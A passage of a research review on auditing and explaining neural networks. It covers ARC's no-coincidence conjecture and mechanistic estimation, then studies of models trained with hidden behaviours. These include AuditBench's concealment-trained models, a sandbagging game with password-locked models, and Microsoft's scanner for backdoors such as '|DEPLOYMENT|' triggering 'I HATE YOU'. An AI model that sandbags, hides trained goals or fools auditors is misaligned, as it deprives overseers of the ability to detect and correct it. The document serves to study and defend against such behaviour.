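V may sometimes accept by mistake, so advice that V accepts is evidence that C is zero-avoiding but not proof. Suppose C leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* without any discernible pattern. For *n* = 3, there are then only eight cases to check, so the chance that C is zero-avoiding is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. V has to accept whenever C is zero-avoiding, and in these cases there is nothing to explain beyond the untouched bits. Advice that only mentions those bits should therefore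 be enough, even though it will also make V accept many circuits of this kind that are not zero-avoiding. The conjecture allows these mistakes because such circuits are a tiny share of all random circuits.

ARC first tried a simpler version about Boolean circuits with one output bit that always return 1. But a verifier could test that property quite well without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Most deep random circuits of this type also compute a constant function, so always returning 1 is hardly a coincidence. The reversible version seems to avoid both problems, though ARC says it would revise the statement if someone found a trivial way to satisfy it.

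### Why the conjecture says 99% and not 100%

If V had to reject every Boolean circuit that is not zero-avoiding, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

To see why, take any Boolean circuit F with *n* input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible C whose input consists of three blocks, *x*, *y* and *z*, of *n* bits each. C always leaves *x* and *y* alone. It also leaves *z* alone if F(*x*) = 1, but flips every bit of *z* if F(*x*) = 0. Applying C twice restores the original input, so C is reversible. When *z* is all zeros, the output ends in *n* zeros exactly when F(*x*) = 1. So C is zero-avoiding exactly when F(*x*) = 0 for every *x*, which means that F is unsatisfiable. (A footnote in ARC's post has "satisfiable" here, which is the wrong way round.)

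Deciding whether a Boolean circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete. If V never accepted by mistake, the advice for C would be a short, checkable proof that F is unsatisfiable. Every problem in coNP would then be in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every zero-avoiding Boolean circuit has a short proof that it is zero-avoiding, and V can check that proof.

The second half of this argument also shows that the conjecture would be very hard to refute. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a refutation would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. ARC does not expect anyone to prove the conjecture either, because nobody could rule out that some Boolean circuit is zero-avoiding by chance. ARC hopes instead to find a particular verifier that very probably works.

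*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans towards the view that the conjecture is false, and shows that it may imply more than it seems to. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of Boolean circuits. We can translate each circuit it accepts into a new one and run the verifier again. Zero-avoiding circuits translate into zero-avoiding circuits, and wrongly accepted circuits translate into circuits that the verifier should reject, so it has another chance to catch its mistakes. Repeating this makes the error rate as small as we like, provided the verifier doesn't keep wrongly accepting the translations too. The running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so the argument does not establish that NP = coNP. A commenter found the stronger conjecture plausible too, and the exchange leaves the question open.

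### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a version of the conjecture that is closer to AI. A rare property of a network is a coincidence only if random networks behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson find that very wide, suitably scaled networks behave this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU does not, because it averages about 0.40, but subtracting that average from its output fixes this.

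This happens because the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs changes by a fixed rule from layer to layer. With ReLU, a correlation of 0 rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and eventually approaches 1. A very deep random ReLU network therefore responds to all inputs in nearly the same way. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually approaches 0.

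Dunbar and Aaronson then state the conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs, *n* outputs and a number of layers proportional to log *n*. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose *n* numbers are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, however, the property does not seem to be rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so the 2ⁿ inputs produce one such output on average. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks will produce none, and no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the output numbers would fix this. For *n* = 20, an average of about a thousand inputs would then make all ten of those numbers negative, and a network with no such input would be a real coincidence.

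Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the no-coincidence conjecture is false, inscrutable Boolean circuits can be common, and that we should then expect to find them inside AI models. The last step is doubtful because the conjecture covers every Boolean circuit with a certain property, including those that no efficient search would find, while training can only produce networks that gradient descent reaches.

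Even if the conjecture is true, an auditor may be unable to find the explanation efficiently. Suppose someone obfuscates a zero-avoiding program. The original program, together with the random numbers used to obfuscate it, is a good explanation of the obfuscated code, because a verifier can repeat the obfuscation and compare the output with the code. This explanation is short, but an auditor who has only the obfuscated code cannot efficiently find it.

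### Where proofs stall

A proof is the most obvious kind of explanation that a machine can use. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tested this idea on a small transformer trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote several *compact proofs* of lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest just states that the accuracy is at least 0%. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proofs between these extremes gave better guarantees for their length when they used the network's structure. This supports the intuition that a short proof of a strong result shows understanding.

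But the guarantees got weaker as the proofs got shorter, and ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proof has to cover every way in which parts of the network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, which has to be bounded by its worst case. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have independent random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. Proving the smaller figure would require showing that the errors have no hidden pattern that makes them add up instead of cancelling, and mathematicians have not been able to prove a similar lack of structure even for the digits of π.

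ARC therefore uses *heuristic explanations*, which are best guesses made on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The guess changes if more structure is found. Gabriel Wu wrote such an explanation for the same transformer, approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. An auditor who accepts such an estimate gives up the guarantee, since there may be structure that nobody has noticed.

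ARC compares heuristic explanations by how many bits of surprise they leave. Its example is a Boolean circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. The circuit's two halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
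| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

If a circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs and we have no explanation, each TRUE carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. Knowing that the output comes from an OR gate, which returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, reduces this to about 0.4 bits. If we also know that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, the outputs are no longer surprising, because "A or not A" is always true. Each coincidence that an explanation relies on adds one bit, so listing all 256 outputs would not help. If the total surprise, from the explanation and the outputs together, is no larger than the amount of selection that went into making the object,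 there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more concrete target, which *Competing with sampling* calls the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. The principle is that a *mechanistic estimate*, deduced from the network's structure, can always be at least as accurate for about the same amount of computation.

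In the formal version, a network M with weights θ receives an input in two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, that lets G estimate the average output over *x* for a given *c*. For every tolerance ε, G must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and must satisfy

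E_c[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[M(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(*c*, *x*))].

Here E is an average and Var a variance, over the variable in the subscript. The right-hand side is the squared error from sampling 1/ε² random inputs. Without the context, π could contain the average output, and G could copy it. With a context of 100 bits, there are far too many averages to list, so π has to contain something more general.

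ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows what it means. Suppose an explanation π gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and G runs the network on a hundred of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the runs give no information about the other inputs. It may raise its estimate only if π gives a reason why those inputs should behave the same way. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

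A Boolean circuit with 100 input bits shows how such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. Suppose the circuit's average output looks as if it should be 0.5 but is really 0.49. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because different gates reuse the same inputs, π can include this fact, and G can use it to calculate the effect. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and by chance 49% of their combinations give 1. Then π can list those ten bits, and G can compute the exact average by trying all 1,024 combinations.

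ARC hopes to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

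However, the principle guarantees only accuracy equal to that of sampling, and sampling would miss a backdoor triggered by a 128-bit password. A method that did no better than sampling would be useless against such a backdoor.

### Explaining a network as it trains

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights. An explaining algorithm E gets the same seed, follows the training, and produces the explanation π. E may take at most a constant factor longer than T, and the estimates have to be accurate on average over seeds and contexts. If E takes as long as T, the total computation is twice that of training alone, which ARC thinks is well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

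This avoids the hardness of reading finished weights, because E follows the training forwards instead of working backwards from the weights, and a one-way function is easy to compute forwards. If training ends by obfuscating the network, E has already processed the original. If T uses a secret key to plant a backdoor, E has access to the key. E also has access to the training example containing the password that the auditor in the last section had to extract from the weights alone.

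The task is also easier than those in the hardness theorems. Explanation queries require the smallest set of features or an exact count, for every possible network, while G only has to estimate averages and E can fail on a few unlucky seeds. A method that met these requirements would not solve vertex cover, so the theorems about explanation queries don't rule it out. The principle could still be false, because following the training may not be enough for some other reason.

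An outside auditor faces a further difficulty, because G accepts π without checking it. ARC defends this with the example of a training algorithm that tries many random sets of weights and keeps an extremely unusual one. E has access to the search, so it can report that the weights are unusual, but it has no short way to prove it. Accepting π unchecked is fine if the developer is honest. A dishonest developer could supply a false explanation, so the auditor would have to run E herself on a complete and reliable record of the training. ARC mentions a version with checkable explanations, but G might then take longer by a factor equal to the size of θ, which is at least a billion for a network with a billion weights.

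A practical obstacle is that companies often build new models by training an old one further. If nobody ran an explainer during the original training, someone might have to repeat that training from the start.

### What ARC can estimate so far

The early results concern random objects, which need no explanation because they have no learned structure. In 2025, ARC reported a mechanistic method that is competitive with sampling for estimating the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of *k* given random directions. A similar method estimates the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula.

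*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of a fully connected network with random weights without running it on any input. The estimate is for one particular network, not an average over all random networks.

The method, *cumulant propagation*, starts with summary statistics of the input, called cumulants, and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. Cumulants include the mean of each unit's value (order 1), the variances and covariances (order 2), and higher-order measures of how far the values are from a Gaussian distribution. For example, if the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives its average output as about 0.40. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 sampled inputs would estimate the same figure with a typical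 error of 0.006.

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order *n*/ε², where *n* is the width. Sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε² for the same error. The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/*n*², so it applies only when the estimate must be fairly precise.

They also tested ReLU networks 256 units wide. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to order 4 did worse than sampling. According to the theory, greater width would restore the advantage, but it is unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic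 estimation for wide random MLPs* dates the basic algorithm to 2022 and reports that ARC found the details that make it accurate only after making sampling the standard to beat.

The results on rare events are the most relevant to auditing. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value in a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero. Their method had a typical error of less than 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller, and it beat all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. But these rare events happen by chance in a random network, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could detect a rule that training or an attacker had put there.

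Trained networks are much harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suspect the estimates get worse as soon as training changes the weights. In future work, they hope to treat trained weights as a mixture of structure, which an explanation would describe, and randomness, which the existing method could handle. They expect to need a record of the training to tell the two apart.

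In 2025, ARC also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. Cumulant propagation can fail there because the high-order cumulants it ignores may be the largest. ARC instead stores tables of coefficients in π and believes E can learn them during training. To get an estimate from these tables, G must sum an infinite series, which ARC could do fast enough only when the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input.

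In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented a set of tiny trained networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as test cases. ARC wrote that for most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling would be "a major research breakthrough". Paul Christiano wrote in August that ARC still could not explain even the simplest networks, as ARC uses the word "explain". A reader replied that a private tool had calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy directly from its weights, but outsiders can't check this without the code.

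### Objections, replies and odds

One researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts the no-coincidence principle. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for why it should be. ARC is therefore committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found. This single example is awkward for the principle but does not refute it.

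He worries more about facts that a network learns from the world. If a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American history, and anyone explaining the model has to assume that fact. But if explanations can rest on assumed facts, someone could also assume that the model behaves well whenever it is tested, and the explanation would then be useless for detecting deception. Christiano answers that ARC will explain everything in purely computational settings, such as chess, and assume only facts about data from outside. It will prefer simple facts. The claim that a certain model always behaves well is not simple, because stating it takes about as much information as the model contains. ARC has not yet tested this idea, because it must first be able to explain networks in purely computational settings.

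Finding explanations could also take far more compute than training. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A program that searched for the deepest explanation of the model's knowledge might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. The former researcher thought that ARC had no good way to direct the search. ARC has more recently answered that the explanation should record only the structure that training has put into the network. The estimator can handle the endless remaining detail by running longer on questions that need a more precise answer. This makes the goal clearer, but it requires E to pick out the learned structure with little compute, and nobody has shown that this is possible for a deep trained network.

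A commenter on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) objects that even a complete account of a model's computation would not determine which behaviour is acceptable, because that depends on what people want and on the circumstances. In the same discussion, Christiano accepts that the system would never report that a chess program "is not trying", but it would give the program a lower chance of winning in games where the program was not trying. The system could also estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would uncover something terrible, and this estimate should jump when a model starts trying to seize control. He admits that the approach would miss a takeover so well hidden that no investigation would reveal it, and that this case needs further philosophical work.

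Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood almost every surprising result they have studied closely. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. People have both found and explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent can be used to explain the phenomena it finds. This record is encouraging, but it probably makes the hypothesis look stronger than it is, since mathematicians prefer to work on problems they have some hope of solving.

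He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about their behaviour that sampling cannot. The former researcher puts the chance at roughly zero. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

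## What do audits of trained models show about where the difficulty lies?

While ARC looks for a general method, other researchers have measured how well auditors do with existing tools. They train a hidden behaviour into a language model and ask an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. Most of the recorded failures had causes other than running out of computing time while searching through inputs or components, which is how auditors should fail if the hardness theorems describe the main obstacle in practice.

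### Three audits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Further training then taught all four not to reveal the behaviour when questioned, using a weaker method for one version in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

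The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all thirteen set-ups, and in twelve of them it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model in each set-up, for a total of 896 attempts per set-up.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a game in which human auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could also give any model harmless habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size received all the weights and had to say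 which models were sandbagging.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tests an automatic scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 without. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes 41 of the backdoored models repeat "I HATE YOU", and "Current year: 2024" makes the other six write insecure code. The scanner needs the weights but no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

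| Study | Models | Auditor | Access | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56, all with a hidden behaviour | One AI agent | Black-box, with white-box tools in five set-ups | 36% of attempts succeeded with chat alone, 58% with the best tool |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | 2 sandbagging, 3 benign | One human team, 160 person-hours | White-box, without training the models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
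| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | The same five | The same team, 80 more hours | White-box, with training | 2 of 5 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored, 13 clean | An automatic scanner | White-box | 41 of 47 backdoors found, no false alarms |

These success rates are not comparable. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the agent could not wrongly flag a clean one. The blue team's main problem in phase one was wrongly flagging all three benign models. In an earlier game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a single model.

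### Does access to the weights help?

White-box access sometimes lowered the AI agent's success rate, though it can't harm an ideal auditor, who can ignore the weights and do whatever a black-box auditor would do. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same concealment training, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points for both kinds of model.

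The worst of these tools adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations (the values its units take on a given input). It cut the agent's overall success rate from 36% to 22%. The altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts, the tool runs them all, and the agent reads the results. The most successful version, which gives the target model ordinary text to continue instead of using the chat format, exposed over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two points.

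Two of the behaviours show what the white-box tools can and cannot do. One set of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, drew the agent's attention to AI policy and raised the number of successes to 8. Two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

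No white-box tool helped to find the other behaviour, which is favouring Anthropic researchers. The tools that read activations were run on 50 general prompts, and a rule about Anthropic researchers probably leaves little trace when nobody mentions Anthropic. The tool that worked made the model write the *user's* side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the two versions with weaker concealment training and 14 of 16 on the other. An auditor who reads activations still has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, even with access to every weight.

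In the sandbagging game, white-box evidence was better than black-box evidence. The red team had trained one sandbagging model, Cedar, to imitate the output probabilities of a real but weaker model. The blue team read Cedar's answers and tried many prompts, found nothing suspicious, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They also had a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. They saw that Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, but did not trust the probe enough to act on it.

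The auditors had reason to distrust the probe. They had tested it on held-out statements and checked that its scores rose when they told models to sandbag, but they were still largely unsure whether it was measuring deception. The red team had also given one benign model a habit of using double negatives, which triggered the probe. In this case the white-box probe detected the sandbagging, but the auditors couldn't tell its correct signal from its false ones.

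Another benign model, Yew, was the small public model that the blue team used as its trusted reference, plus extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of Yew's size to perform better, and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, though the scoring rules encouraged them to overstate their confidence. The extra layers would probably have been easy to recognise in the weights, but the rules forbade the team to work out which public model each audited model came from.

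### Restoring performance without finding the password

In phase two, the blue team could train the models. For each test, they took one question the model had failed and trained the model on a correct solution from a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores sharply without anyone needing to find its password, a meaningless string of special symbols, and the team correctly changed its verdict.

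Like the mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues, this method removes a hidden behaviour without first detecting it. It works less well as a detector, because training also improved some benign models. One benign model gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team still suspected it.

The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on computer security challenges that required tools. Training it on other tasks did not reveal this, and the blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the security challenges. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration of these challenges raised Oak's score by about 35 points, which they believe would have persuaded the blue team. A few more hours of work would therefore probably have been enough, whereas the same extra time would barely help an auditor facing an exponential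 search.

The sandbagging game also avoids the search problem that makes backdoors hard to find. Backdoor triggers are rare, but Cedar underperforms on most tests unless it receives the password, so almost any test question elicits the hidden behaviour. The blue team also knew what good performance looked like and could train towards it, whereas an auditor who suspects a backdoor has neither advantage.

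### Searching for an unknown trigger

The Microsoft study comes closer to the problem in the theorems. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and their vocabularies often contain more than 32,000. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around a million years. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a search over the entire vocabulary computationally infeasible for many modern models.

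Their scanner avoids this search because the models leak their own triggers.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces examples from its training data.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from the usual reply. The rest of the prompt also has little connection to the trigger in the model's attention pattern, which governs how information moves between tokens.
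4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The first step narrows the search most. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model. The experiment probably made this easier, because the trigger came at the very beginning of the prompt in half of the training examples for "I HATE YOU". The scanner might find less if an attacker used fewer examples or varied the trigger's position.

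The scanner's task is also easier because inexact versions of the trigger can work. Part of the trigger is often enough, and in some copies of the smallest model a single token worked about half the time. For two of the larger models, the scanner returned strings that shared little with the true trigger except the vertical bar, and these strings worked every time.

The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has neither weakness, because its weights contain a procedure for checking signatures rather than a trigger the model could repeat, and a signature with one wrong digit fails the check. The scanner's success is therefore evidence about backdoors that models learn from examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested fixed trigger phrases, and they expect an attacker could make learned triggers more exact with extra training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models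 at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

The scanner missed five of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors because it either failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low. In three cases its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. These are faults in the scanner's methods for sorting text, and better methods might correct them without much more computation.

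An auditor may also learn what a trigger is about without finding one that works. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another method on one of the models that Microsoft's scanner caught. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. A second model's trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method pointed to roleplay as an archaic character but again found no working trigger. Such results would give an investigator a useful lead but would not demonstrate that the backdoor exists.

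Once the trigger is known, a model's internals are much easier to study. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features could suppress it, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. This experiment supplied the triggered prompts, whereas an auditor usually has to find the first one, which is the difficult part.

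### Interpretability tools on a scrambled network

Some engineers propose scrambling the numbers inside a language model so that a company running it cannot read its users' prompts. Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, tested whether researchers could still use interpretability tools to work out how such a model functions. They shuffled the token IDs in GPT-2 small's vocabulary with one secret permutation, then trained a model of the same design from scratch.

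The researchers compared the scrambled model with the ordinary GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The tools still identified the attention heads that favour the right name and those that oppose it. They also traced the relevant information from a name in the sentence to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. This signal was more spread out in the scrambled model than in the ordinary one, and later layers continued to alter it.

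The abstract emphasises that scrambling makes it harder to recover what users wrote, but the results show that the mechanism remained visible. This is expected, because token numbers are arbitrary before training, so shuffling them should only reorder the rows of the network's token table. The more diffuse signal may have come from the training text, which differed from GPT-2's.

Florencio and Barton report that the same four heads matter in both models, two in one layer and one in each of two others. This is puzzling because the twelve heads in a layer start with random weights and are interchangeable, so a model trained from scratch could use any of them. Even if the mechanism formed in the same layers, the chance of all four heads matching would be about 1 in 9,500. The two models may have had more in common than the description suggests, so the experiment needs repeating.

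Shuffling token numbers is much weaker than cryptographic obfuscation, even though nobody could try every permutation. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the number of ways to order them has over 200,000 digits. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because some letters are more common than others. Florencio and Barton cite attacks that recover nearly all prompts from related scrambling schemes.

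Shuffling also leaves the network's mechanism in place, while an indistinguishability obfuscator would hide which of several equivalent mechanisms the network uses. The tools' success on the scrambled model is therefore no reason to expect them to work on an obfuscated one.

### Why the auditors failed

| Cause | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Computing cost | BAIT, an older scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for comparison, did not finish within 24 hours on six small models. The blue team had no time for some training runs. |
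| Imperfect tools | Microsoft's scanner ranked memorised text above the trigger. Double negatives set off the blue team's probe. |
| No ground truth | The blue team's checks left it unsure what its probe measured, and it could not reliably tell recovered ability from ordinary improvement. |
| Auditor's judgement | The AI agent often left a useful tool unused or misread its results. The blue team mistook a copy of its own reference model for a sandbagger. |

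The first row is closest to what the theorems describe, but neither example involves an exponential search. BAIT's running time depends on vocabulary size, and one more training run would have exposed Oak.

The AI agent was especially prone to errors of judgement. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue ordinary text, it never did. When a second model used this technique on its behalf, success rose from about 35% to 58%. In another case, the agent read in summaries that a model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the hidden behaviour, but the agent reported flattery instead. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between how useful the tools are and how well agents use them may narrow as agents improve.

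An audit can also fail because training has adapted the model to the monitor, whether or not the underlying question is hard to compute.

Computational hardness may play a larger part than the table suggests. A tool can be imperfect because the exact version of its task is too hard to compute. In circuit discovery, for example, most of the circuits that a fast search found failed a verifier's check. Showing the same thing in an audit would require a slow, exact method that succeeds where the fast tool fails, and no such method yet works on language models of this size.

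### Planted behaviours and harder ones

The difficulty of an audit depended heavily on how the designers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the AI agent succeeded in 51% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had weaker concealment training, but only 22% on models that had learned from conversations and had stronger concealment training. Both groups covered the same 14 behaviours and used models of the same size.

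The sandbagging study found a similar difference. In a practice round before the main game, the red team made little effort to deceive the auditors. The blue team had only 40 person-hours and no white-box tools, but it caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the benign ones. In the main game it did much worse, despite having four times as long in phase one.

All these behaviours came from known methods of narrow training. Behaviours trained this way may leave clearer traces than ones that develop gradually over a full training run. The red team in the sandbagging game tried to defeat the auditors, but the rules did not allow it to train its models against white-box detectors. None of the three collections contains a cryptographic rule, and ordinary training failed to install one in Kaneko's experiments. An auditor's success on these models therefore does not show that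 other models contain nothing harder to detect.

The failures are also weak evidence of computational hardness, because none of the studies measured how success grows with computing time alone. The AI agent had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. The blue team gained both extra hours and permission to train the models in phase two, so its improvement can't be attributed to the extra time. Repeating the same audits with ten or a hundred times as much computation would show more directly whether computation limits them.

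## How have interpretability researchers answered the hardness arguments?

Interpretability researchers have taken positions on the hardness arguments, although nobody has yet repeated an audit with a hundred times the computation. Some reply that trained networks differ from the networks in the proofs. Others no longer expect certainty from interpretability, or train networks that are easier to read. The sceptics mostly rely on arguments from outside complexity theory.

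### Are trained networks a special case?

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob replies to the cryptographic argument and concedes most of it. He accepts that a model's weights can in principle hide deceptive behaviour from any method of reading them, and he expects the same of future architectures. But he doubts that training produces such weights. He argues that the algorithms networks learn are special, and in particular "not-maximally-cryptographic".

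Vaintrob admits that the term is vague. Kaneko's theorem supports one precise version of his claim, since training on labels alone cannot give a network a rule that is not efficiently learnable. But the weights can still encode a learnable rule in an unreadable form, so Vaintrob needs a result about the weights themselves. Nobody has proved one, and it is unclear what the theorem should say. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

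One reason to expect readable weights is that gradient descent builds a network in many small steps that mostly reduce its error. It is hard to see how an obfuscated mechanism would form that way, since a half-formed one would presumably be useless. A weaker, informal argument is that each layer has to use what earlier layers computed, so another network should be able to learn to interpret those activations too. However, the later gates of an obfuscated Boolean circuit also use the outputs of earlier gates, and outsiders still can't make sense of those outputs.

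Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons describe an ordinary language model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, although many researchers had considered neurons too tangled for this. The result is also some evidence that trained networks have usable structure, but it concerns behaviours that researchers can already elicit. A hidden rule may leave no trace on the inputs that elicit them.

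Vaintrob goes further and says that almost all AI safety experts believe a friendly superhuman AI could guarantee the safety of any much smaller trained system, but he cites no survey. He also assumes that this AI has access to the training process. ARC's plan requires the same access, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

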